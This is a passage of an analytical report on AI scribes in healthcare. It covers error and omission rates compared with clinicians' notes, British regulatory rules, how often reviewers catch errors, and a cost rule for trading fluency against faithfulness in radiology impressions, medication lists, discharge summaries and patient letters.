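Clinicians make mistakes in their notes too. Asgari and colleagues cite an estimate that human notes contain at least one error and four omissions on average. Their own system averaged 0.4 hallucinated sentences and 3.8 omissions per note, so it appears slightly better. The abstract reports that the best versions made fewer *major* errors than people do, but that comparison is too generous to the system because the human figure, as they quote it, includes minor errors. The two sets of counts also come from different reviewers, and *One note in three* shows how much the choice of reviewer can affect the count.

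Studies that judge AI and human notes by the same standard avoid this problem, and most have favored the human notes. *One note in three* summarizes two of them. In one, by a company that sells an AI scribe, reviewers found hallucinations in 31% of AI notes and 20% of physicians' notes on the same visits. In the other, 30 raters compared notes by 11 AI scribes and 18 people on five standard cases, without knowing which were which. The AI notes scored lower on every aspect of quality.

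*Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes*, an older comparison, had similar results. Physicians' summaries averaged 4.90 out of 5 for correctness and 4.50 for patient safety, while the model's averaged 4.52 and 4.06. The physicians' summaries were also more readable, so the model had no advantage in fluency to offset its errors.

These results call for some caution. The 20% rate for physicians probably includes true facts that they knew from elsewhere, as happened with the human-written summaries in Hegselmann's study. The blinded comparison used a version of a common rating scale that can be very unreliable. When people rated 220 emergency notes twice on that scale, the correlation between the two ratings was only 0.07. In Van Veen's study, by contrast, GPT-4 invented less than the experts, although it was condensing short written texts rather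 than writing up a conversation.

The blinded comparison is probably still the best guide, since it tested many products on identical cases. It suggests that scribe notes are somewhat worse than notes people write when they have time and know their work will be assessed. Notes that clinicians write at the end of a long clinic may be worse than those. According to Healthwatch England's *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026), it remains unclear whether scribe notes contain more or fewer inaccuracies than clinicians' own.

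British medical records contained errors before scribes became common. Pharmacy Business' *1 in 4 adults have spotted errors in their NHS medical records* reports an earlier survey for Healthwatch, the patient watchdog for England, that covered missing diagnoses and medications as well as wrong personal details. The one-in-four figure can't serve as a baseline for scribes because it is a share of people, each of whom may have decades of notes, and it includes only errors that patients happened to see.

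### What British regulators require

Under guidance the MHRA published on 29 July 2026, a scribe is a medical device if its maker intends it to suggest diagnoses or treatments, or to order tests by itself. It is not one if its maker intends it only to transcribe or summarize conversations, draft letters and discharge summaries, or suggest codes for a clinician to review. Two of the guidance's examples do exactly the same thing, but one is a device because its maker advertises that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning".

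The distinction affects how much a maker has to prove. Devices must comply with medical device law, and those in class IIa or above need certification from an outside body. The guidance leaves oversight of other scribes to the health service, although in all five of its examples of exempt products, a clinician is expected to review the output. The exemption even covers products that write discharge summaries from patient records, one of the hardest tasks described in this report.

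For hospitals in England, the main rules come from NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products*. It asks a hospital to:

- appoint a clinical safety officer
- prepare a safety case and a log of hazards
- audit its notes regularly
- make sure that users approve any output before anyone acts on it.

Suppliers can join a national registry by certifying themselves. NHS England checks only that their submissions are complete, and leaves each hospital to define its own measures of accuracy.

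Much of the responsibility then falls on individual clinicians. NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* says they are professionally responsible for information an AI scribe collects on their behalf. NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), a joint letter with the MHRA to hospital leaders, repeats that users must review and approve the output. It also asks boards to consider automation bias, people's tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

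Doctors have objected to the ruling. The Royal College of Physicians argues that a summarizing scribe does more than transcribe, because it selects which information is important enough to include. The number of omissions in Asgari's study supports this argument. The college adds that suppliers previously needed a basic device registration to join the NHS registry. BMJ Group's *AI scribes* also reports the complaint that the ruling relies on doctors to judge the accuracy of products they have no training to assess.

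The rules may change. MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026) published its recommendations on 10 September, and the government promised a separate response. According to HSSIB's *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations on safe adoption of AI* (2026), one recommendation is that the MHRA should advise manufacturers on human factors when they design and test AI devices. Human factors include how well a busy person can check the software's output. The advice might not cover the many AI scribes that are not currently classed as devices.

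Official approval does not guarantee accuracy. Ars Technica's *Your doctor's AI notetaker may be making things up, Ontario audit finds* (2026) describes AI scribes that Ontario's government had recommended to doctors. The province's auditor general reviewed tests of the scribes on two simulated consultations and found incorrect, incomplete and invented content. Even if the tests had found no errors, two consultations would have given almost no assurance about rare ones.

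### How often reviewers catch errors

The British rules depend on clinicians to catch scribes' errors. *From authoring to editing*, a paper on training junior doctors to use scribes, points out that this requires clinicians to be good at reviewing and to actually do it. It finds that published research on scribes has measured neither, because it has focused on time saved and clinicians' workload.

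Clinicians miss some errors. Healthwatch England collected 44 accounts from the public, several from patients who had noticed mistakes that a professional had missed. One of these patients, who worked in healthcare, found a wrong diagnosis in a summary of their own care. The Next Web describes another case, in which a scribe recorded that a doctor had advised a patient to keep taking Prozac, though the doctor had neither prescribed nor mentioned the drug. Healthwatch invited people to send in their accounts, so the accounts can't show how common such misses are.

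The most direct test of how often reviewers catch errors used patient messages rather than clinical notes. In *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*, Biro and colleagues (2025) had 20 primary care physicians answer simulated patient messages using AI drafts, four of which contained planted errors. On average, the physicians missed about two-thirds of the errors, and 35–45% of the physicians sent a given faulty draft unedited.

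If the physicians at Davis had missed serious errors at that rate, about 3.5% of signed notes would have contained one, compared with 5.3% of drafts. That is roughly 270 of the 7,545 notes they wrote during the two-month pilot. The calculation is only illustrative. A physician checking a note has just spoken to the patient, which should help, but a note is longer than a message and contains more to check. The physicians in the experiment also faced no real consequences, and nobody knows whether planted errors are as easy to catch as natural ones.

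The software company measured physicians' edits to 960 notes in actual use at Davis. The physicians changed a median of 9% of the words and left 14.9% of the notes exactly as the scribe had written them. They reported no problems in about two-thirds of the drafts they assessed, so light editing doesn't prove careless review. The difference between physicians is more worrying, with average changes ranging from 1.9% to 69.3% of the words. Some of that reflects personal style, but it is hard to believe that everyone was checking equally closely.

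*One note in three* cites a scribe company's study in which an automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of the company's AI notes, while clinicians working without help found them in 6.2%. The clinicians may have missed many errors, or the automated reviewer may have raised many false alarms. The two percentages alone aren't enough to tell which.

Pointing out possible errors to clinicians may not solve the problem either. Two clinicians who checked samples for *One note in three* judged 45 of 46 proposed errors to be genuine, including all 13 that the AI models had rejected. Nearly all of them may have been real, but the researchers acknowledge that clinicians may instead tend to agree when told a sentence is an error. If so, a checker's false alarms could lead them to delete correct statements. A hospital that adds an automatic checker should therefore test how clinicians respond to wrong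 warnings as well as right ones.

We can learn little from official incident reports about the errors that reviewers miss. According to Patient Safety Learning, the MHRA's reporting system received only five reports about scribes in the 12 months to the start of May. Experts had expected more and suspected that many healthcare providers didn't know about the system or were too busy to use it. Clinicians also can't report errors they don't notice, so the number would be low whether scribes were very accurate or review was very poor.

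### Whether fluent errors are harder to catch

The evidence that reviewers miss more errors in fluent writing is indirect, because none of these studies changed a text's fluency while keeping its errors the same. The Next Web states as fact that busy clinicians glancing over the notes miss errors because the notes are fluent and plausible. *One note in three* predicts that readers will easily pass over an invented date, but presents this as an inference from the form of the errors because it didn't measure what signing clinicians catch.

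*Transforming Cardiology with AI* offers some support from everyday use at one clinic. The scribe there turned the stomach drug pantoprazole into *plantenzorg*, Dutch for plant care, and the heart drug nebivolol into a sentence saying the patient reported no fun. Both errors are easy to spot. In another draft, after a patient had talked about having cancer, the scribe wrote "Advice: continue chemotherapy", a well-formed sentence that would look normal in a cancer clinic's letter. The cardiologists caught this error too, but they can't list the errors they missed.

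The earlier findings on automatic detectors (Hron and colleagues) and on crowd workers reading reworded summaries (Durmus and colleagues) also fit the claim, but neither study tested clinicians. A fluent system is usually more capable too, so its remaining errors may be hard to catch because they are subtle, and might be just as hard to catch in clumsy prose.

Biro's experiment is consistent with the claim but doesn't test it. The physicians missed most of the errors in fluent drafts, but they might have missed as many in stilted drafts if they were short of time or trusted the software. Automation bias can occur without fluent prose, as when people rely too much on a number or a warning light.

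A less fluent system might not help reviewers catch errors, because awkward wording warns a reader only if false sentences are awkward more often than true ones. If half of a system's false sentences are garbled but only 5% of its true ones are, a garbled sentence is much more likely to be false than a clear one, and a reader should check it. But if the system writes so awkwardly that half of its true sentences are garbled too, garbling no longer helps the reader find a false one, such as an invented diagnosis of pneumonia.

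Plain writing might also help by making a note faster to check. A reviewer can probably check a list of drugs, doses and frequencies against their memory of a conversation more easily than a smooth paragraph containing the same facts. This favors clear layout and short text, which a fluent model can also produce if prompted.

An inexpensive experiment could largely settle whether a note's writing style affects how often clinicians catch its errors. Researchers would write each note in polished prose, clipped phrases and awkward prose, keeping the facts and planted errors the same. They would assign the versions to clinicians at random, give them the usual clinic time for review, and count the errors they corrected and the true statements they wrongly changed. The researchers would need about 135 chances to catch an error in each version to distinguish a catch rate of one third from one half,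 and somewhat more if the same clinicians read several notes.

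## When fluency is worth a loss in faithfulness

A hospital choosing between a plain system and a fluent one has to weigh what readers gain from better writing against the errors that reviewers miss. Patients gain a lot from readable text, while the benefit to doctors is small or uncertain. A system that suits a patient letter may therefore be a poor choice for a medication list.

### What patients gain

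*Large language models for simplifying radiology reports* (Alabed, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) combined 38 studies in which language models rewrote radiology reports for patients. On average, readers rated their understanding at 2.16 out of 5 for the original reports and 4.04 for the rewritten ones. But people can misread a report they think they understand, so comprehension tests are better evidence.

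*Improving patient communication and understanding of medical reports through text simplification* (Stephan, Schumacher and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test with 576 people who had no medical training. Each person read either a doctor's document or ChatGPT's simplified version and answered questions about it. For an MRI report, the share of correct answers was 53.7% with the original and 80.3% with the simplified version. The researchers generated ten versions of each document and used one they had checked for completeness, so the result shows the benefit of a reviewed simplification.

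The benefit also depends on the reader. *Psychological Impact of AI-Simplified Brain MRI Reports* (Alarifi, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested 803 people, most of them graduates. Simplifying the report raised their average score only from 5.61 to 5.78 out of 7, probably because they already understood most of the original. Simplification made no difference to their anxiety.

Simplification can remove facts that patients need. Holderried, Sonanini and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of GPT-4–Generated Discharge Letters on Patients’ Medical Comprehension*, gave 48 people trained to play patients a hospital discharge letter and GPT-4's patient-friendly version of it. The readers missed 34.8% of the safety points in the original and 24.3% in GPT-4's version, but both figures exclude 5 of the 72 points because GPT-4 had left them out. If those five counted as missed, the figure for GPT-4's version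 would rise to about 29.6%. Assuming that readers of the original missed the five at the usual rate, its figure would stay at 34.8%, and the omissions would cancel about half of the benefit.

Readable text can also save patients time. In *A Prospective Controlled Trial of Large Language Model-based Simplification* (2025), which enrolled 200 people with cancer, the median reading time was seven minutes for a standard CT report and two minutes for a simplified one. Radiologists found factual errors in 6% of the simplified reports, and most of these errors were severe. The time saving was smaller in *Enhancing Physician-Patient Communication in Oncology Using GPT-4 Through Simplified Radiology Reports*, where average reading time fell from 675 to 590 seconds, although it rose from 446 to 583 seconds for lung cancer reports.

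These studies measured the benefit of plain language, which is only part of fluency. A standard radiology report reads naturally to a radiologist without being in plain language. None of the studies compared a smooth patient letter with a clumsy one that used the same simple words. A hospital that wants to know how much its own patients gain has to test people rather than simulate them with a model. In *Large Language Models’ Simulation of Patient Comprehension of Discharge Summaries*, all four models overestimated how easily patients could find information.

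### What clinicians gain

Doctors already know the vocabulary, so they have less to gain. *Radiology report* cites several earlier studies in which a report's format had no significant effect on reading time or comprehension. More recent studies of structured reports, which set out findings under fixed headings, have had mixed results. In *Multidisciplinary attitudes towards LLM-structured oncologic CT reports*, 66 readers found structured reports about as readable as free text but much easier to search. In *Impact of structured reporting on interpretability of PSMA PET/CT*, referring doctors could easily extract information from 69% of free-text reports but 50% of structured ones. The structured reports also lacked key information more often (54% against 36%), which may be partly why doctors trusted them less.

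A good draft could also reduce editing. In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, editing changed 31.5% of the text in hospital-stay summaries drafted by a model and 44.8% in those drafted by a physician. But lighter editing may reflect either a better draft or a less careful review.

*Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025) shows how hard it is to tell these apart. Nine eye surgeons answered patients' questions about cataract surgery, either from scratch or by editing GPT-4o's drafts. An answer took 28 seconds on average with a draft and 52 from scratch. The surgeons left about three-quarters of the drafts unchanged, and editing the others took 50 seconds each, so nearly all the time saved came from the unchanged drafts. One surgeon kept a draft's advice to wait a week before washing the hair because it was "not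 completely wrong", although he would have said two weeks.

Across two ways of editing, the surgeons made 63 deletions, 43 additions and 27 corrections, but only 9 changes to wording or structure, so better prose would save them little editing.

Better prose also cannot supply facts that the model never received. In *Actionable Feedback*, Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026) studied 30,000 consultations from an AI scribe already in use. They estimate that more than 45% of the notes clinicians edited had at least one change that the model's input did not support. Some of these changes probably recorded observations that nobody said aloud. Training a model on the edited notes could teach it to invent such details. In a test that used simulated edits to discharge summaries, this kind of training increased unsupported content.

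### A rule for choosing

A simple rule can combine these benefits with the risks. For each system, let:

- $e$ be the number of errors per draft
- $d$ be the share of errors that reviewers catch
- $h$ be the cost of an uncaught error
- $r$ be the cost of reviewing a draft
- $u$ be the value of readable text to its readers.

The number of errors left after review is $e(1-d)$. If $\Delta$ means the fluent system's value minus the plain system's, the fluent system is worth choosing when

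$$\Delta u > h\,\Delta[e(1-d)] + \Delta r$$

Omissions need a separate term because reviewers probably catch fewer of them and their cost may differ. With $o$ omissions per draft, a share $d_o$ that reviewers catch and a cost $h_o$ for each one they miss, the rule becomes

$$\Delta u > h\,\Delta[e(1-d)] + h_o\,\Delta[o(1-d_o)] + \Delta r$$

The numbers in this example are invented:

| | Plain system | Fluent system |
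|---|---|---|
| Errors per draft | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Share of errors caught | 80% | 60% |
| Errors left after review | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Omissions per draft | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Share of omissions caught | 30% | 30% |
| Omissions left after review | 0.070 | 0.042 |

The fluent system makes a third fewer errors than the plain one, but a third more errors remain in its drafts after review. If only false statements mattered, the fluent system would therefore be less safe, despite being more faithful. It would be safer if reviewers caught more than 70% of its errors, leaving fewer than the plain system's 0.06 per draft, or if they caught fewer than about 73% of the plain system's errors.

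Suppose an uncaught error or omission costs \$1,000 on average, and a fluent draft takes half a minute less to review, which saves \$1 if a doctor's time costs \$120 an hour. The fluent system's extra 0.02 errors per report cost \$20, but its 0.028 fewer omissions save \$28, so it is worth choosing even if readers gain nothing from its style. If we ignored omissions, its readability would have to be worth more than \$19 per report.

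Improving review may be worth more than switching models. At 0.20 errors per draft, catching another tenth of them leaves 0.02 fewer uncaught errors per draft, worth \$20 in this example. That would pay for ten more minutes of a doctor's time on every draft.

A hospital can measure $e$ by having clinicians audit drafts, and $r$ by timing reviews. Finding $d$ is much harder, because nobody has measured how often reviewers catch the same errors in plain and fluent clinical text. The value of $h$ is a judgment about harm, and it varies so much between errors that a hospital should apply the rule to serious ones separately.

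Estimates of the harm from an error should also include its later copies. Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026), in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, added an unsupported possible diagnosis to hospital records and had models summarize the patient's stay. Gemma 4 26B, the main model they tested, repeated the diagnosis in 24.6% of summaries when it was one that often accompanies the patient's main illness, and in 16.1% when it was one that rarely does. Standard quality scores did not detectably change. At a rate of 25%, four later summaries based on the same record would produce one more copy on average. The copies nearly always kept the word "possible" or similar wording, but even a possible diagnosis can lead to unnecessary tests.

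### Three texts for clinicians

For a radiology impression, the rule gives little weight to style because the reader is a doctor, the evidence that polished prose helps doctors is weak, and an error can change the patient's treatment. A hospital should choose the system that leaves the fewest serious errors and omissions after a radiologist has reviewed its drafts. That system may well write fluently, since a fixed template can make it easier to leave out a finding that has no heading. If the radiologist has just read the scan, $d$ should be higher than for someone checking a stranger's report, although automation bias could still reduce it.

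Writing a medication list as prose has almost no benefit. A wrong dose or a missing drug can be dangerous, and a plain list is probably easier to check than prose. If the hospital's prescribing system already holds the list, ordinary software can copy it without a language model. If the drugs appear only in a conversation or in old notes, a model has to extract them. The smaller models described earlier tended to leave drugs out of long lists, so a capable model that produces a plain list is probably the best choice.

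Patients should get a prose explanation of their drugs alongside the list. In Holderried's study, the patient-friendly letter helped most with medication, where it raised the share of points that readers fully reported from 50.8% to 66.9%.

The choice is less clear for a discharge summary written for the next doctor. A connected account can show why one treatment replaced another, which a list of events may not, so $u$ is larger. But omissions are harder to catch, because the reviewer has to remember or search a whole chart. In the Dutch comparison of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries, both had a median total score of 14 out of 15, because the AI summaries' conciseness offset their missing content. A hospital should not accept that trade-off automatically, since a missing test result can do far more harm than a few extra sentences.

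A hospital may not need a frontier model to save time on drafting. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* tested an 8-billion-parameter model that ran inside the hospital. Physicians took 57% less time to write emergency discharge notes with its help, and the notes were slightly better. This was a simulation, and emergency notes are usually shorter than summaries of a long stay, but the result suggests that a hospital should include a good local model in its comparison.

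### A letter to the patient

Readability matters most in letters to patients. A patient who can't understand the original may miss a dose or an appointment, so $u$ includes harm avoided as well as convenience. But patients can rarely compare the letter with their chart, so someone has to catch any errors in the letter before the hospital sends it.

In *Adversarial Evaluation of Large Language Models for Patient-Friendly Radiology Report Summarization*, Paschali, Aali and colleagues (2026) tested how closely models follow a report when its details change. They replaced one to 16 terms in the impressions of 300 radiology reports, for example changing "mild" to "severe". Six models then summarized the altered impressions for patients, and GPT-5 judged the summaries. The ranges in the table cover results from a detailed prompt and a short one.

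| Model | Parameters | Faithfulness score, out of 1 | Summaries with a hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | Undisclosed | 0.85–0.86 | 28–30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Undisclosed | 0.70–0.76 | 35–36% |
| MedGemma | 27 billion | 0.67–0.71 | 41–42% |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | Under 0.50 | 61–66% |
| Qwen 3 | 4 billion | Under 0.50 | 61–71% |

The faithfulness score is the share of summaries that preserved the facts the researchers had not altered. A summary could preserve all of those facts and still add something, so the last column is separate. Even GPT-5-mini often lost details that affect how worried a patient should be. Its summaries did not reflect 23.7% of the changes to anatomical terms and 22.3% of those to expressions of certainty, but only 8.1% of those to disease names. They missed more than half of the changes involving the word "suspicious".

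This is fairly strong evidence against using a small general model for the job with prompting alone. It is weaker evidence about small models trained for the task. The researchers did not test readability, so they could not measure a trade-off with fluency. The error rates may not apply to normal reports, because some substitutions made the text implausible. When the researchers removed content instead of changing it, GPT-5-mini hallucinated in 14–18% of summaries.

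However, GPT-5 may have missed many hallucinations. Two radiologists also rated 105 of GPT-5-mini's summaries, and at least two of the three assessors found a hallucination in 66 (63%) of them. That is about twice the highest rate for GPT-5-mini in the table. The radiologists often disagreed with each other too, so neither figure is exact.

Of the 100 hallucinations in the 66 summaries, 45 were follow-up recommendations that the report did not support, and only two were invented diseases. A reviewer could therefore catch many of them by checking every sentence that tells the patient what to do next.

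A patient letter can't be strictly faithful, because explaining a medical term usually means adding information. *Enhancing the quality and trustworthiness of large language model-generated summaries* reports a hallucination rate of 40.6% for plain-language summaries by human experts and 9.6% for scientific summaries by a model. The summaries came from different datasets, but the researchers think much of the gap reflects helpful explanations. A letter can say that a pleural effusion is fluid around the lung without support from the chart, because that is general knowledge, but an instruction to return for a scan in three months needs that support because it concerns the patient's own care. A reviewer should still check that both are correct.

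Some omissions are acceptable too. In *Development and expert radiologist validation of a custom pipeline for simplification*, none of the patient versions of 100 cancer CT reports left out a finding that called for action, but 39 left out minor findings such as kidney cysts. The same omission could do more harm in a report for another radiologist, who may later need to know whether a cyst has grown.

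For patient letters, then, the rule usually favors a fluent, capable model whose drafts a clinician checks. Checking may not take long. In *Large language models versus expert clinicians in optimizing Chinese patient education materials*, reviewing an AI draft took 5.1 minutes on average, compared with 18.5 for rewriting the material from scratch, and accuracy was equal. Those materials were general leaflets about jaw disorders, though, and a clinician would also need to check a letter about one patient against the chart.

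### Mixed designs

A hospital can often avoid choosing between fluency and faithfulness by using different methods for different parts of a document. In one design, ordinary code supplies the critical facts and a language model writes the text around them. *Think Fast, Talk Smart* (Cheng, Han and Sun, 2026) tested this design on sleep data from 20 people over 280 nights. Code compared each measurement with the person's usual value, chose which one to report and decided which explanations the data supported. A model then put the result into words.

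With this design, an average of 0.7% of numerical claims were wrong across six models, compared with about 24% when the same models did all the work in one step, with examples in the prompt. The choice of model also mattered much less. GPT-5 nano and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both had an error rate of 0.4%, although Sonnet cost over 40 times as much to run. Handing only the numerical comparisons back to a model raised the average error rate to 16.9%.

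This is good evidence for the old idea, also used in SumTime, of settling the numbers before choosing the words. But sleep trackers produce tidy data, and code can't reliably extract facts from a rambling consultation. The design suits laboratory results, drug doses and measurements that the hospital already stores in separate fields.

The fluent text can also help a reviewer check its facts. In *Towards Verifiable Text Generation with Symbolic References* (2023), the model wrote references to data fields within its sentences, so a reader could trace each value to its source. This cut average checking time by 20%. In the rule, faster checking lowers $r$, and the links might also raise $d$ if reviewers use them.

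Fixed fields don't always save time. *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation* (Takayama, Sado and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial with 17 eye doctors in Kyoto. A light model, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, extracted facts from simulated records into a template, and the doctors edited the result. They spent about 59 seconds less on discharge summaries and 53 seconds more on referral letters than doctors who wrote without the model, but both differences could be due to chance. The researchers suggest that referral letters vary more, so a rigid template needs more rewriting.

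The edited drafts scored higher than the doctors' unaided work, with 7.8 out of 10 against 6.9 for discharge summaries and 8.0 against 6.8 for referrals. The model's unedited drafts scored lowest, at 6.0 and 5.3. Only one specialist rated each case, so the exact scores are uncertain, but the gap between edited and unedited drafts is a good reason to edit them.

Another mixed design keeps a plain clinical record and generates a separate version for the patient. A clinician checks the patient version against the record, and later doctors work from the record. The hospital should also keep the patient version out of the input to other models. Liu and colleagues found that adding AI-written summaries to a record made later AI summaries slightly worse. Using a model merely to reword existing notes had no measurable effect, so the harm seems to come from changes in content rather than from fluent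 wording.

A hospital can also combine models of different sizes. In *Verification Turns Capability Gaps into Routing Decisions*, Fatehi, Ghaffari and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model to write notes from synthetic consultations. Automatic checkers looked for unsupported claims, missing facts and inconsistencies between sections, and sent faulty notes back for up to two revisions. If a note still failed, GPT-4.1 wrote a new one, which the checkers also tested.

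The small model's notes passed the checks in 188 of 250 cases, but only 26.8% would have passed without revisions. The combined system reached 249, against 246 for GPT-4.1 alone. No clinician judged the notes independently, so passing the checks does not establish that a note is accurate. The checkers also ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 through an outside service, so the hospital would still have to send every transcript out. A hospital that wants a small model for privacy would need to run the checkers locally as well, and measure how many serious errors they miss.
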